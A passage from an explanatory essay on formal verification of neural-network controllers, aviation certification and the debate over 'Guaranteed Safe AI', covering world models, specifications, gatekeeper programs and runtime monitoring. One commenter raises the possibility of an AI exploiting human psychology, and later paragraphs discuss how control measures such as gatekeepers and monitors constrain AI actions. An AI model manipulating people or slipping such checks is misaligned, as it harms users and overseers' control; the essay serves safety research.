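An alternative is to compute the system's possible states one step at a time. These reachability tools are more automatic, but they cover a limited period, rarely more than a few hundred steps according to Daggitt and colleagues. The bounds can also get looser at every step.

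Suppose a tool encloses all possible states in a square, and the system rotates them by 45 degrees at each step. The true set of states stays the same size, but if the tool draws a new upright square around the rotated one each time, the sides grow by a factor of √2 per step. After ten steps, they are 32 times their original length. This is called wrapping error, and something similar happens when interval bounds pass through a network's layers.

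*Closing the Loop* describes CLIPPER, a tool that treats the controller and the system's motion as one long computation. It first computes a box for each step. If the boxes are too loose to prove the property, it uses linear bounds that relate later states to the initial one, and splits the problem into cases. It can split a state in the middle of the run as well as the initial state. With the same number of cases, splitting in the middle of the run made the final set of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks.

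The evaluation used 12 problems with 10 to 50 steps each. The specification holds in eight of them, and CLIPPER certified six of those eight. None of the six tools in the comparison certified the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

Even the successful proofs apply to a simplified model of the motion. The real systems change continuously, but the evaluation divides time into steps and holds the rate of change constant during each one. Applying the result to the continuous system also requires a bound on the error this approximation introduces.

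### Mathematical certificates and regulatory certification

Researchers say that a verifier "certifies" a network when it proves a property of that network. In aviation, certification means that an authority approves a product for use. The verifier's proof can be part of the evidence for approval, but it does not replace the authority's decision.

Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark to the competition with this use in mind. Its networks use a series of sensor readings to estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when conditions change, or to lie in an expected range. In Ladner and colleagues' report, the company describes checking correctness and robustness as a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions.

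A robustness proof would address only part of what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The guidance combines "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, with an analysis of the system's intended use, human factors and ways to reduce the remaining risk. EASA worked with Collins on a 2023 report about formal methods for learning assurance.

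The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It can help an assessor choose and document a method, but someone still has to decide whether the proved radius, and the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds, are good enough for a particular use.

### Guarantees for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to extend this kind of evidence to much more capable systems. Its framework combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that testing is not enough, and that developers of sufficiently risky AI should have to provide evidence as strong as society requires for aircraft and nuclear power plants.

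The framework resembles the car proof on a far larger scale, and the main objections concern its world model and specification. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, getting accurate enough data about a system's starting conditions would be very hard. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly notes that researchers do not know what much of human RNA does.

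Ammann replies that a model can be sound without being exact. If nobody can predict a temperature beyond knowing that it stays below 50, the model can allow every value below 50, and a proof that works for all of them is still valid. Verifiers do the same when they replace a ReLU with a triangle.

The drawback is also the same, since a looser model may be too loose to prove anything. In the car example, allowing the wind to change by 2 per step raises the limit on the position from 3 to 4. Bringing the limit back to 3 would require the network's own error e to stay below 0.25 instead of 1.25. If the wind can change by 2.25 or more, this proof fails even for a network with no error. So Ammann's reply is right in principle, but whether it helps depends on how much uncertainty a particular system can tolerate. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds accepts that the approach suits well-understood,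 closed domains, but calls the claim that useful sound models are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration. The car and dosing proofs of 2026 don't settle this disagreement, because both use simple physical models.

Writing the specification may be even harder. A commenter on Dickson's post considers a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a remote database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. A proof can show that the program meets its own specification, but proving that it never harms another system would require a specification that describes every way other systems can fail. Another commenter, replying to Ammann, asks how anyone could specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology.

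Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that engineers should design systems to be provably safe instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. His example is a machine that synthesises DNA. A safety board can approve a list of sequences and the machine can refuse all others, so nobody needs to prove which sequences are harmless to people. This makes the property easy to state, but the approach relies on the board's judgement and works only where people can list the acceptable actions in advance.

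Dickson also objects to promises of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that the framework does not require a 0% failure rate, because the specification can allow some probability of harm. This is a fair correction, although such a probability is only as reliable as the world model used to calculate it.

The proponents do not expect to bound the output of a large language model directly, and Omohundro agrees that this is unlikely to be practical for transformers. He instead proposes requiring the AI to supply a proof with each proposed action, which a simple "gatekeeper" program checks before allowing the action. The network can then remain unverified, but the gatekeeper still needs a specification and a model of what the action will do. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026. AI has since passed that level, which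 makes proofs easier to produce but does not show that a specification describes the right thing.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a different approach. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to extract a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. This proof applies to the network only if someone also proves that the network and the program always give the same answer, so it is safer to run the program instead.

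Ammann suggests monitoring the system in operation and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the world model. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring a good idea but argues that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But every guarantee in this section depends on assumptions about the world, which monitoring can test. In the car example, a monitor could detect that the wind had changed by more than 1. By then the car might already be outside the range that the proof covers, so we would need separate evidence that the backup can recover from there.
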